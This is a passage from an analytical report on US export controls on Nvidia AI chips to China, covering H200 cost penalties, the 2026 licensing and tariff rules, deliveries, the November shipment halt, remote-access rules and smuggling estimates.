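In December 2025 the higher figure was still hypothetical. IFP reports that Nvidia had trained a model in FP4 without losing much quality, but the model was small, with 12 billion weights. OpenAI had used 4-bit numbers to train its GPT-OSS model, but it mixed them with longer ones, so the chips had to do the arithmetic at FP8 speed. Industry experts told IFP it was an open question whether developers would find a way to train entirely in FP4. Google and Anthropic had less reason to try, since they used chips from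 Google and Amazon that don't support 4-bit training.

A partial switch is more likely than a complete one. If a developer moved half of its arithmetic to FP4 and kept the rest in FP8, the B300s would finish in two-thirds of the time, and the H200's penalty would rise from 1.45 to about 2.2.

#### If the buyer pays the 25% charge

Trump's announcement came with a condition that the government would receive 25% of H200 sales. If Nvidia added the whole charge to its prices, and it applied to complete servers, the server cost in the table would rise by a quarter:

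0.87 × 1.25 + 0.43 + 0.15 = 1.67

If Nvidia sent only the chips through the United States and the buyer got the rest of the server elsewhere, the charge would apply to about 80% of the server's value, and the penalty would be 1.63. Even the higher figure adds less to the penalty than modest use of FP4 by competitors would. Nvidia later reported that it could not pass any of the charge on to customers, so 1.45 is the better estimate for a buyer who could get the chip.

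### Inference: between equal cost and five times the cost

IFP puts the H200's penalty for inference at between 1 and 5, depending on the workload. It starts from Nvidia's claim that the GB200, a Blackwell system that joins 72 chips, has 30 times the H200's inference performance per chip. IFP then divides that figure by three factors:

- **FP4:** Nvidia compared FP4 on the GB200 with FP8 on the H200. IFP divides by 2, because developers were not yet using FP4 arithmetic on a large scale. An H200 can also store a model's weights in FP4 and calculate in FP8, which saves the same amount of memory traffic.
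- **Networking:** Nvidia's test used a large mixture-of-experts model that had to answer quickly. H200 servers have fast links between only eight chips, and in this test they lost speed when the work spread to 16, 32 and 64 chips. IFP divides by 3.5 on the assumption that a buyer could connect more H200s with fast links.
- **Price:** IFP divides by 2.5 because the H200 is cheaper.

The result is 30 ÷ (2 × 3.5 × 2.5), or about 1.7. When users accept very slow answers, about four tokens a second, networking matters less and Nvidia's own advantage falls from 30 to 5. The same adjustments then give a penalty of 1.

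The highest figures apply to large mixture-of-experts models that answer at normal commercial speeds. Experts told IFP that running one on H200s in ordinary eight-chip servers costs 2.5 to 5 times as much. This part of the range is probably more relevant to Chinese companies, since DeepSeek's and Tencent's leading models are of this kind. Nvidia once marketed equipment that could link 256 Hopper chips at high speed, but IFP found that it no longer appeared to be on sale. IFP suggests that Chinese engineers might be able to build something similar, noting that Google linked 16 A100s in 2020 by joining two eight-chip systems.

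The lower end of the range looks too favourable to the H200. IFP adjusts for price by a factor of 2.5, but at its own rental prices a B200 server costs only 1.57 times as much as an H200 server. IFP supports its figure of 1.7 with a test in which the B200 was 4.3 times as fast, with both chips using FP8 and neither having a large fast network. At IFP's rental prices, the H200 in that test would cost about 2.7 times as much per token as the B200.

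The costs can still be equal when reading the weights from memory is the only bottleneck, as in the calculation that gave 1.08. But Nvidia's tests suggest that many real services also benefit from Blackwell in other ways.

### The January 2026 rule

BIS put Trump's decision into effect with a rule it announced on 13 January 2026. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have both a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

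The Bureau of Industry and Security counts every kind of working memory towards the second limit, including the GDDR memory that Nvidia used in the RTX Pro 6000D. The Bureau does not limit the speed of the links between chips, but it requires exporters to report it.

The limits closely follow two existing products:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth, gigabytes a second |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
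| AMD MI325X | about 20,800 | about 6,000 |
| January 2026 limit | 21,000 | 6,500 |
| Nvidia B30A (reported) | about 30,000 | 4,000 |

AMD's chip is within about 1% of the TPP limit, while the H200 is at only three-quarters of both limits. Nvidia had designed the A800, H800 and H20 to fit limits the government had already set, but this time the government chose the chips first and then set limits that would allow them.

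The B30A exceeds the TPP limit because of its FP4 speed. If BIS had counted only FP8 speed, the chip's TPP would have been between 18,000 and 20,000, within the limit.

#### The conditions for a licence

To get case-by-case review, the exporter must certify, among other things, that:

- the sale will not delay any order from American customers for advanced chips, or divert factory capacity that would otherwise serve them
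- the total processing power it has sent to China in that product will not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States
- neither the buyer nor anyone using the chips remotely is a military or intelligence organisation
- the buyer checks its customers' identities and has described its physical security
- a cloud company using the chips will not pass the weights of models trained on them to customers it has not disclosed
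- an independent laboratory based in the United States will test every shipment there before export.

The laboratory can test a sample from each batch to confirm the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, link speed and memory capacity. It must not have a financial interest in the sale.

Two of the rule's conditions remove the reason to make another chip specially for China, even one just inside the numerical limits. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, and exports can't exceed half of American shipments of the same product. A chip sold only in China would have no American shipments, so its quota would be zero.

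In *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, McGuire doubts that the certifications can work. He argues that the rule would block most or all exports if officials applied it strictly, because memory for AI chips is so scarce that almost any production for China affects American supply. He says a loosely applied rule would not address the security concerns behind it, since the Commerce Department has few ways to prove that a certification is false. He adds that the most likely buyers include Tencent, which the US Defense Department lists as a Chinese military company.

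#### The separate 25% tariff

The Trump administration collects its 25% through an import duty that took effect on 15 January. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the export rule gives case-by-case review only to chips that are tested in the United States and shipped to China from there. Nvidia therefore has to import the chips into the United States first, and it owes the duty when it does.

The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) applies the duty to two narrow ranges:

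| | TPP | Memory bandwidth, gigabytes a second |
|---|---|---|
| First range | 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 |
| Second range | 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 |

The proclamation names no chips, but the law firm White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) concludes that the ranges are meant for the H200 and the MI325X. American buyers rarely have to pay the duty, because it does not apply to chips for large US data centres, research, startups, repairs, public bodies, or consumer and industrial products. An importer that sends the chips on to China can't claim the duty back.

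The first range is so narrow that it excludes the H100, whose memory bandwidth of 3,350 gigabytes a second qualifies it for case-by-case review without making it subject to the duty. The H100 does arithmetic as fast as the H200, so a company that wanted chips mainly for training could avoid the duty by buying H100s, if Nvidia had any to sell and BIS granted a licence.

### How many chips the cap allows

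The cap covers each product from its first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the licence application. It therefore counts several years of American sales. Analysts had to estimate those sales:

| Source | American sales | Chips allowed for China |
|---|---|---|
| IAPS | just under 2 million H200s and MI325Xs in 2025 | about 890,000 |
| CNAS | not stated | almost 900,000 H200-equivalents |
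| McGuire | about 2 million H200s and 2 million H100s | about 1 million H200s, and perhaps 1 million H100s |

The first estimate comes from *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), and the second from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026). Both are American think tanks. McGuire's total looks too high. IFP estimated that companies worldwide had installed only about 3.6 million H100s, H200s and H800s by the end of 2025, which is below McGuire's figure of 4 million for Nvidia's US sales alone.

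IAPS calculates that even 890,000 H200s would increase the processing power China would otherwise have in 2026 by more than 250%, and McGuire gives the same percentage for a million. Both figures depend on low estimates of Chinese production. Epoch AI expects Huawei alone to make chips equal to 880,000 H100s in 2026. The H200 matches the H100 in arithmetic speed, so on that estimate the full quota would roughly double the processing power of the new chips China could get that year.

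The effect on memory could be greater. The United States does not allow companies to sell advanced HBM to China separately, but each H200 contains six stacks of it, so 890,000 chips would contain about 5.3 million stacks. The Chinese memory maker CXMT would produce 2.2 million in 2026, according to a SemiAnalysis projection cited by IFP.

IFP's price comparison with Huawei also suggests that the number of chips available matters more than their cost here. It found that, per dollar, the H200 offers about 16% more arithmetic and 32% more memory bandwidth than the Ascend 910C. Nvidia's better software would add to those savings, but a company that could not get enough 910Cs would gain far more from being able to buy H200s as well.

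### Dependence on American technology or added supply

The Trump administration argued for selling the H200 on the grounds that China would buy or build AI chips anyway, so it was better for those chips to be American. Bloomberg's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025) reports that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, supported the sales as a way to bring American competition to Huawei's home market. When the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

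Huang had made a similar case for Blackwell. He estimated that about half of the world's AI researchers were in China, so losing the market there would mean losing many of the people who write software for AI chips. After the White House refused the B30A, he warned that China could take the lead in AI, according to The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia's downsized AI chip*.

Sales could make China more dependent on Nvidia by taking customers from Huawei, which would then have less money and experience to improve its chips. They could also keep Chinese developers writing software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, which would make it harder to switch later.

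IFP and McGuire reject the first of these because they think Huawei is limited by how many chips it can make rather than by demand, so H200s would simply add to China's supply. IFP also expects the Chinese government to guarantee demand for Huawei's chips by requiring some organisations to buy them. It cites a forecast that SMIC would increase its output of processors for Huawei about 2.75-fold during 2026, and thinks H200 sales would not change that plan.

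This argument is convincing as long as Huawei remains short of memory and manufacturing capacity. Nobody on the other side has produced evidence of large numbers of unsold Huawei chips. The argument would weaken if Chinese production grew enough to give buyers a real choice.

The software argument is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on Huawei losing sales. A developer with plenty of H200s has less reason to spend months making its models work on Huawei's chips. IFP accepts that a total ban could push expert companies such as DeepSeek into improving Huawei's software. But it says this had already begun, because the Chinese government had made DeepSeek work with Huawei's chips even though DeepSeek owned Nvidia chips. IFP also says better software would be of little use if Huawei couldn't make enough chips to run it.

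Sales could therefore increase both China's dependence and its computing power. The administration's case holds only if the added dependence matters more than the added computing power. That is difficult to show, because dependence gives the United States an advantage only if it is willing to cut off supplies later, and chips already sold would keep working after a cutoff.

#### How much the American lead would shrink

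To gauge the effect on supply, IFP compared the computing power that the United States and China would each gain from chips made in 2026. It estimated that the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much as China if there were no exports or smuggling. Unlimited H200 exports would sharply reduce that lead, but IFP's figures for the reduced lead are inconsistent. The report's summary gives 6.7 to 1.2 times. The main text gives 4.0 to 1.3 times in one case and 6.7 to 2.1 times in another, and says that American companies use FP4 in both. The first was presumably meant to be the case without FP4.

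The differences are too small to affect IFP's conclusion, but they make the lowest figure uncertain. All these ranges assume no limit on quantity. McGuire's December analysis assumes Nvidia would export 3 million H200s in 2026, and the cap in the January rule is about a third of that number. He says 3 million would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

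Exports could also reduce American computing power. The H200 and Blackwell chips use the same type of memory and similar manufacturing processes, and IFP says that a silicon wafer yields more computing power when made into Blackwells than into Hopper chips such as the H200. If factories were already full, each wafer that Nvidia moved from Blackwells to H200s would lower the world's total computing power. The rule forbids such diversion, but McGuire thinks this is one of the certifications the government could not check.

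IAPS is more concerned with who would use the chips. It estimates that 100,000 H200s could in theory let DeepSeek serve more than 800 million users a month. It also points to dozens of Chinese military tenders for tools built on DeepSeek's models, and argues that an American exporter can't find out what happens to a chip once it is in China. Even perfect control over the chips would not stop the military from using a model that a civilian company has trained.

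#### Beijing's response

Both sides assumed Chinese companies would be able to buy the H200. IFP expected strong demand because China had no equivalent chip and had not restricted this one. McGuire thought Beijing's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get something better.

Within days of Trump's announcement, Sacks said that China was rejecting the H200 in favour of its own chips and that he was no longer sure the strategy would work. In January the law firm Covington (2026) noted reports that the Chinese government had told several companies it would approve H200 imports only in special cases, such as university research. If that policy lasted, H200 sales could not make China much more dependent on American chips or add much to its supply of chips.

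## What reached China in 2026: H200 licences, deliveries and the November halt

Every H200 that Nvidia sold to China in 2026 needed approval from both the US and Chinese governments. The US licensed far more of the chips than China let in, and Nvidia stopped shipping them in November.

### From licence to delivery

By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, but Nvidia had not delivered any. In July a unit of the telecoms company ZTE and two other firms were among the latest to get US approval for advanced Nvidia and AMD chips, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

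The delay was on the Chinese side. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that every purchase needed separate approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. Huang told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero.

On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that there had been "very few" shipments. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) also quotes him as saying "it's trivial". He said his department had given Congress a confidential list of licence applications, but he gave no public total.

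AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) attributes Beijing's restrictions to China's wish to depend less on American technology. Bargaining can't be the whole explanation. McGuire had thought that Beijing refused the H20 to get a better chip, but Beijing also kept out most H200s after Washington offered that much better chip.

The first large deliveries came in the summer. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Financial Times reporting cited by Tom's Hardware. By November several big Chinese internet companies had obtained about that many. That is enough to train large models. On the assumptions used earlier for Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, 10,000 H200s would finish the model's training run in about 10 days, compared with 68 days on the same number of H20s.

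The US licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips. Chinese regulators wanted companies to keep most of the chips off the mainland and directed them to Hong Kong. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so chips there could still qualify for the more lenient January policy. Buyers could not easily have chosen Malaysia instead, because the January rule in the Federal Register kept a presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites in third countries.

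In early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, pending permission to enter the mainland. In eight-chip servers, each drawing the 10.2-kilowatt maximum that IFP gives, they would need about 765 megawatts, not counting cooling. Hong Kong did not have enough power to run them, so they were not reducing anyone's computing costs while in storage.

### Sales of $2.4 billion in one quarter

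At the end of August, Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue from them*). But it sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper data-centre products there in the quarter ending 25 October.

That $2.4 billion is 40 times the $60 million of H20s that Nvidia had sold under its 2025 licences, but less than 3% of the company's total data-centre revenue for the previous quarter, which was $89 billion (Global News, *Nvidia data centre revenue more than doubled to $89B*, 2026).

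Nvidia did not say how many chips it had sold or at what price, but IFP's figures allow a rough estimate. IFP put the price of a B300 at $53,000 and found that an H200 server rents for 55% as much as a B300 server. If the chips' prices have the same ratio, an H200 costs about $29,000, and $2.4 billion buys about 83,000 of them. At $25,000 each, the number would be 96,000, and at $35,000 it would be 69,000.

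| | H200s |
|---|---|
| US licences, if ten companies could each buy 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| In storage in Hong Kong, early November | about 600,000 |
| Implied by $2.4 billion of sales at $29,000 each | about 83,000 |
| Reported deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent by August | about 20,000 |

Nvidia's sales therefore used about 8% of the licensed allowance. The allowance may be somewhat lower than a million chips, since 100,000 was a maximum for each company and IAPS estimated that the January rule's cap would permit only about 890,000 in total. Even at that lower figure, Nvidia had sold less than a tenth of the allowance.

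The estimate fits the reported deliveries, because 83,000 chips would supply about eight companies with 10,000 each. It also suggests that Nvidia had not counted most of the Hong Kong stock as sold, since those 600,000 chips would be worth more than $17 billion at $29,000 each. Nvidia may have sold fewer than 83,000 H200s, because the $2.4 billion covers Hopper data-centre products generally and may include other chips or equipment.

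Together, 83,000 H200s would have a little under a tenth of the processing power that Epoch AI expected from all of Huawei's AI chips in 2026. That is useful to the companies that got them, but far less than the full quota, which could have doubled China's new supply.

The US government collected more from these sales than from sales of the H20. If customs officials valued the chips at their sale price and the 25% duty applied to all of them, it would have collected about $600 million, compared with at most $9 million from the H20 arrangement.

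### The halt on 17 November

On Nvidia's earnings call of 17 November, Colette Kress said that "we are no longer shipping" licensed Hopper data-centre products to China. She was interim chief executive because Huang had resigned the week before. Nvidia's new forecast included no such sales, but that alone would be weak evidence of a halt, because its August forecast had included none either.

Kress did not give a reason for the halt or say whether it was permanent. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", but this does not explain the decision.

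Beijing's restrictions are one possible cause. With 600,000 chips already waiting in Hong Kong, Nvidia had little reason to send more. But this doesn't explain why it would stop supplying the smaller batches that Beijing did approve.

Pressure in Washington could explain that. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports that Huang resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. A company in that position might well avoid even legal sales to China for a while, though this is speculation.

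Huang returned as chief executive on 23 November, but by early December Nvidia had not announced that shipments would resume. He testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (PBS News, 2026) reported that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. He also said that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Newsweek, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

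The senators' opening statements suggest that licensed sales had little support left on the committee. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, saying that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying to justify his chip sales to China. Other senators had already proposed letting Congress review licences for such sales.

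### The November rule on overseas data centres

The day before Kress announced the halt, BIS issued a rule that threatened Chinese companies' main alternative to buying chips, renting them abroad. The rule took effect on 19 November.

BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In May 2026, BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance that sellers needed a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, but it did not require genuine data-centre operators to stop their existing work.

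The new rule controls the chips in the data centre. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, a seller needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries, or to their foreign subsidiaries. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. Several other terms make the rule hard to avoid:

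- Data centres that share work over a network count as one.
- The requirement still applies if an operator buys chips for permitted customers and later uses them for Chinese ones.
- Operators that already provide more than the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold is about 758 H200s. It is only about 215 B300s, because TPP counts their FP4 speed. For a customer that doesn't use FP4, the older H200 is the better choice under this limit, because 758 H200s provide about 1.5 times as much FP8 arithmetic and twice as much memory bandwidth as 215 B300s.

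#### What a Chinese company can still rent

A Chinese company could still train a modest model without exceeding the threshold. DeepSeek-V3's main training run would take about five months on 758 H200s. By comparison, Colossus had more than 250 times as many chips of that class.

Inference is easier to divide than training. A company could rent a small number of chips from each of several unconnected data centres and send each user's request to one of them. A training run can't be split that way, so the rule should raise the cost of training more than the cost of inference.

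The export controls also leave a large gap. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published by SemiAnalysis, points out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. This option may not last, because a bill that has passed the House would extend the controls to remote access.

#### How much rental costs could rise

Suppose operators with licences now charge Chinese customers 30% more, to cover legal costs and because they have fewer rivals. The penalty for renting would rise from about 1 to 1.3 against a foreign competitor that also rents, and from 1.5–2 to 1.95–2.6 against one that builds its own data centre. At the upper end, Huawei's 910C would start to look competitive for 16-bit training, with a penalty on paper of 2.4 against Nvidia's B200. The 30% is invented, but a large increase is plausible if BIS grants few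 licences.

Supply was already shrinking by early December. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro could not deliver servers that customers there had ordered. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects.

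Those sales could also widen the gap. If the chips go to operators who serve customers elsewhere, computing becomes slightly cheaper for China's competitors while it becomes more expensive for Chinese companies.

#### Smuggling may have supplied more than the licences

Nanos and colleagues also estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At about 1.9 kilowatts per chip, the figure for a B300 server, that would be nearly 800,000 chips, or fewer if the 1.5 gigawatts includes cooling. That is far more than the tens of thousands Blablová and Rahman estimate for 2024, though the two estimates cover different periods.

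Part of their evidence is customs data. By value, China reports importing 75 times as many servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records the country it ships to, so many servers must reach China through other countries. The customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China, so this gap alone doesn't prove smuggling. Shipments through Indonesia and Malaysia are stronger evidence, because the average value per server was $350,000 to $450,000, much more than ordinary servers cost.

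The analysts estimate the smuggling trade at $11 billion or more in 2026, over four times Nvidia's licensed sales in the October quarter. Even if the true figure is half their estimate, smuggling exceeded licensed sales.

### A list price for a chip that buyers can't get

The H200's training penalty of 1.45 against the B300 is calculated from prices and specifications, so it was the same in May, when no chips had arrived, as in October, when tens of thousands had. After the halt, the figure still referred to the H200, though Chinese companies could no longer order that chip from Nvidia.

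Consider a company with a US licence for 100,000 H200s that gets permission from Beijing to import 10,000. It wants the full amount of computing for FP8 training. Its average penalty depends almost entirely on where it finds the other 90%:

| Source of the other 90% | Penalty on that part | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| More H200s, if Beijing allowed them | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Rental abroad, at twice the cost of owning B300s | 2.0 | 1.9 |
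| Huawei 910C | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| No source | none | undefined |

The Huawei figure assumes that a 910C costs $26,000, a B300 costs $53,000, and a 910C server draws 80% as much power as a B300 server. The figure is high because the 910C has no native FP8 arithmetic.

The company may not be able to buy enough 910Cs even at that price. To replace 90,000 H200s in FP8 training, it would need about 237,000 910Cs, more than half of the 430,000 that Epoch AI expected Huawei to make in 2026. Two companies in the same position would together need more than the year's expected production, so they would bid up the price or one of them would not get the chips it needed.

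A company limited to 10,000 H200s needs at least ten months for a training run that would take one month on 100,000 chips. Its cost per unit of computing doesn't reflect this delay. The company pays 1.45 times as much per unit as a foreign competitor, which may not seem like a high penalty.

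## The cases compared: when the penalty shrank and when it grew

The earlier sections measure the penalties against different reference chips: the A100 for the A800, the H100 or the B200 for the H20, and the B300 for the H200. Some of the difference between the penalties therefore comes from improvements in the chips Nvidia sells outside China. Del Sozzo and colleagues at the research group MIT FutureTech compared the chips allowed under three sets of rules with a single reference, the B300.

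### 102 Nvidia chips on one scale

The researchers collected specifications for 102 data-centre chips that Nvidia released between 2007 and 2025. They used Nvidia's documents where they could, filled gaps from two hardware databases and inferred some missing values. They then estimated a constant growth rate for each property by fitting an exponential curve.

| Property | Growth per year | Growth per dollar per year |
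|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | 62.3% | 40.8% |
| 32-bit speed | 51.4% | 31.3% |
| Memory capacity | 23.4% | 9.0% |
| Memory bandwidth | 22.6% | 7.8% |
| Price | 14.8% | |

Among the 68 chips with usable prices, release year explains about 90% of the variation in FP16 speed per dollar but only 40% of that in memory bandwidth per dollar, so the 7.8% is a loose estimate.

The researchers checked each chip's total processing performance (TPP), silicon area and link speed against the export thresholds. They then divided the B300's TPP by that of the best chip Nvidia could export. The B300 performs 14,000 trillion FP4 operations a second, so its TPP is 56,000 (14,000 × 4 bits).

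| Policy | Best exportable chip | TPP | Gap in TPP | Gap in TPP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 rule | H800 | 15,832 | 3.54 | not given |
| Thresholds of early 2025 | H20 | 2,368 | 23.6 | 5.16 |
| H200 approved, December 2025 | H200 | 15,832 | 3.54 | 2.57 |

The gap is 3.54 in two rows because the H800 and the H200 have the same arithmetic speed, but the policies were quite different. The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if both its TPP and its link speed were too high. If that rule had lasted until 2025, Nvidia could probably have sold China a B300 with a slower link, and the gap in TPP would have been 1. Del Sozzo and colleagues could only count chips that exist, and Nvidia had no reason to make that one.

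The study also covers only Nvidia's chips. Including AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,800 and qualifies for the same lenient licensing policy as the H200, would reduce the latest gap to 2.7.

### How a moving frontier widens the gap

When the H800 was on sale, the best chip elsewhere was the H100, which has the same TPP, so the gap was 1. The figure of 3.54 compares the H800 with the B300, which came out in 2025, about two years after the US government banned the H800. The H20's gap against the H100 was 6.7.

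The study's figure of 23.6 is the product of two changes. The October 2023 rule multiplied the gap by 6.7, and Nvidia's progress from the H100 to the B300 multiplied it by another 3.5.

Nvidia's newest chip in late 2026 was Rubin, the successor to Blackwell. The Vera Rubin system joins 72 of these chips in one rack. Nvidia lists each chip's speed without sparsity as 35,000 trillion operations a second in FP4 and 17,500 trillion in FP8. Either figure gives a TPP of 140,000.

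| | H100 | B200 | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,832 | 36,000 | 56,000 | 140,000 |
| Multiple of the H800's or H200's TPP | 1.0 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 8.8 |
| Multiple of the H20's TPP | 6.7 | 15.2 | 23.6 | 59 |
| Multiple of the H20's memory bandwidth | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.8 |

The B300 led the H200 by a factor of 3.5 when President Trump approved the H200, and within a year Rubin led it by a factor of 8.8. Rubin's lead is also harder to dismiss, because it is just as large in FP8, while much of the B300's lead depends on FP4, which developers were not yet using for large training runs. In FP16, Rubin is only four times as fast as the H200. FP16 speed still matters to many developers, since IFP reports that most models in 2025 were trained in 16-bit formats.

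Rubin was already selling in large numbers. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter. In early December, an Nvidia vice president, Ian Buck, said the company was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month, according to *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026). That is about 72,000 Rubin chips a month, which together do as much FP8 arithmetic as 637,000 H200s. Nvidia's sales to China in the quarter ending in October came to perhaps 83,000 H200s.

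#### What Rubin does to the cost penalty

Nvidia's product page gives no price for Rubin, so its effect on the penalty per dollar is unknown. Rubin is 3.9 times as fast as the B300 in FP8, so if a B300 costs $53,000, a Rubin would have to cost about $206,000 for the H200's penalty per dollar for FP8 arithmetic to stay the same. If a Rubin cost $100,000, that penalty would be about twice what it was against the B300.

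Nvidia also says that Vera Rubin produces text at a tenth of the cost of the equivalent Blackwell system. If that held generally, the H200's inference penalty would rise tenfold. But the comparison uses a single model and is meant for services that must answer very quickly. When IFP examined Nvidia's earlier claim that Blackwell was 30 times better than the H200, it reduced the advantage to 1.7 times for many workloads, so the tenfold claim probably needs a similar reduction. For training, Nvidia expects Vera Rubin to need a quarter as many chips as Blackwell, which is close to the 3.5-fold difference in arithmetic speed between the two systems' chips.

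#### Where the frontier hardly matters

The H20 does not fit this pattern when it generates text. At $11,500, it offers memory bandwidth for about $2,900 per terabyte a second. Rubin has 19.2 terabytes a second, so it would match that value only if it cost about $55,000, roughly the price of a B300. A chip that Nvidia weakened for China in 2023 may therefore still be cheaper, for work limited by memory speed, than a chip two generations newer. (This counts only the price of the chips. A buyer would need nearly five H20s for each Rubin, and would have to connect them.)

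The different growth rates explain this. After three years, a chip with no penalty today would have a penalty of 2.8 for FP16 arithmetic, which grows 40.8% a year, but only 1.25 for memory bandwidth, which grows 7.8% a year.

#### Will the gap last?

Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that export controls can keep the gap open for long. They point to Britain's bans on exporting textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, which failed to stop the United States and continental Europe from building textile industries. They also doubt that Nvidia's chips will keep improving at the same rate, because some of the recent gains came from shorter number formats and from joining several processors in one chip, and Nvidia can repeat these steps only a limited number of times.

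McGuire expects the gap to widen in the near term. From Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans, he calculates that Nvidia's best chip will have seventeen times the TPP of Huawei's best in the second half of 2027, up from about five times in 2025. Both views could be right, since the British bans took decades to fail. McGuire's projection is more relevant to a company buying chips in the next few years, although it depends on Nvidia and Huawei keeping to their plans.

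### Why the estimates for the H200 differ

Del Sozzo and colleagues put the H200's gap per dollar at 2.57, while IFP's figures give about 1.4. Most of the difference comes from FP4, which the B300 supports and the H200 does not. The B300's TPP is 56,000 in FP4 but 36,000 in FP8. If both chips use FP8, Del Sozzo and colleagues' figure falls to 1.65.

The rest comes from prices. The highest price in Del Sozzo and colleagues' data is $55,000. If that is the B300's price, their ratios imply about $40,000 for an H200 and $12,000 for an H20. IFP's figure implies an H200 price of only $30,000 to $33,000.

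| How the H200 is compared with the B300 | Penalty |
|---|---|
| TPP per dollar, with Del Sozzo and colleagues' prices | 2.57 |
| FP8 speed per dollar, with the same prices | 1.65 |
| FP8 speed per dollar, according to IFP | 1.4 |
| FP8 speed per dollar of server rental | 1.23 |
| FP8 training cluster, including networking and energy | 1.45 |

IFP's figures for a single chip and for a whole cluster are close partly because two effects happen to offset each other. H200 servers rent for less than would be expected from the chips' prices, but the buyer has to connect and power more of them.

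The H200's price is the weakest part of all these estimates. In its October 2025 report, IFP cited prices of $40,000 to $55,000 for an H200 and $400,000 to $500,000 for a server with eight of them. If an H200 server cost $450,000 and a B300 server cost IFP's estimate of $530,000, the cluster penalty would be 1.9 instead of 1.45. Those H200 prices date from May 2025 and may have fallen as more Blackwell chips became available.

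#### How much the H200 improved on the H20

By Del Sozzo and colleagues' figures, replacing the H20 with the H200 halves the gap per dollar, from 5.16 to 2.57. The choice between FP4 and FP8 doesn't affect the halving, because it changes both gaps by the same proportion.

For a training cluster the improvement is larger. IFP's October report gives a price of about $150,000 for a server with eight H20s and a power draw of 4.2 kilowatts. Matching one B300 server takes 15.2 of them, so the penalty is:

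15.2 × (0.71 × 0.28 + 0.19 + 0.10 × 0.28) = 6.4

Networking alone accounts for 2.9 of this. With the H200 the penalty is 1.45 to 1.9, so for companies that could get the chip, the approval cut the cost of FP8 training to between a quarter and a third of the cost on H20s.

### The chips side by side

The table below lists the results for each chip. The limits and features come from the rules, specifications and press reports. The penalties for the A800 and H800 are calculated as if each cost as much as the chip it replaced.

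| Chip (compared with) | Limit met | Feature cut | Training penalty | Text generation penalty | Availability in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 (A100) | 2022 limit on link speed | NVLink, by a third | 1.03, calculated from measured delays | 1.0 on one chip, calculated; unknown on several | Until October 2023; number unknown |
| H800 (H100) | 2022 limit on link speed | NVLink, by 56%, and 64-bit arithmetic | Up to about 1.2, calculated | 1.0 on one chip, calculated; unknown on several | Until October 2023; number unknown |
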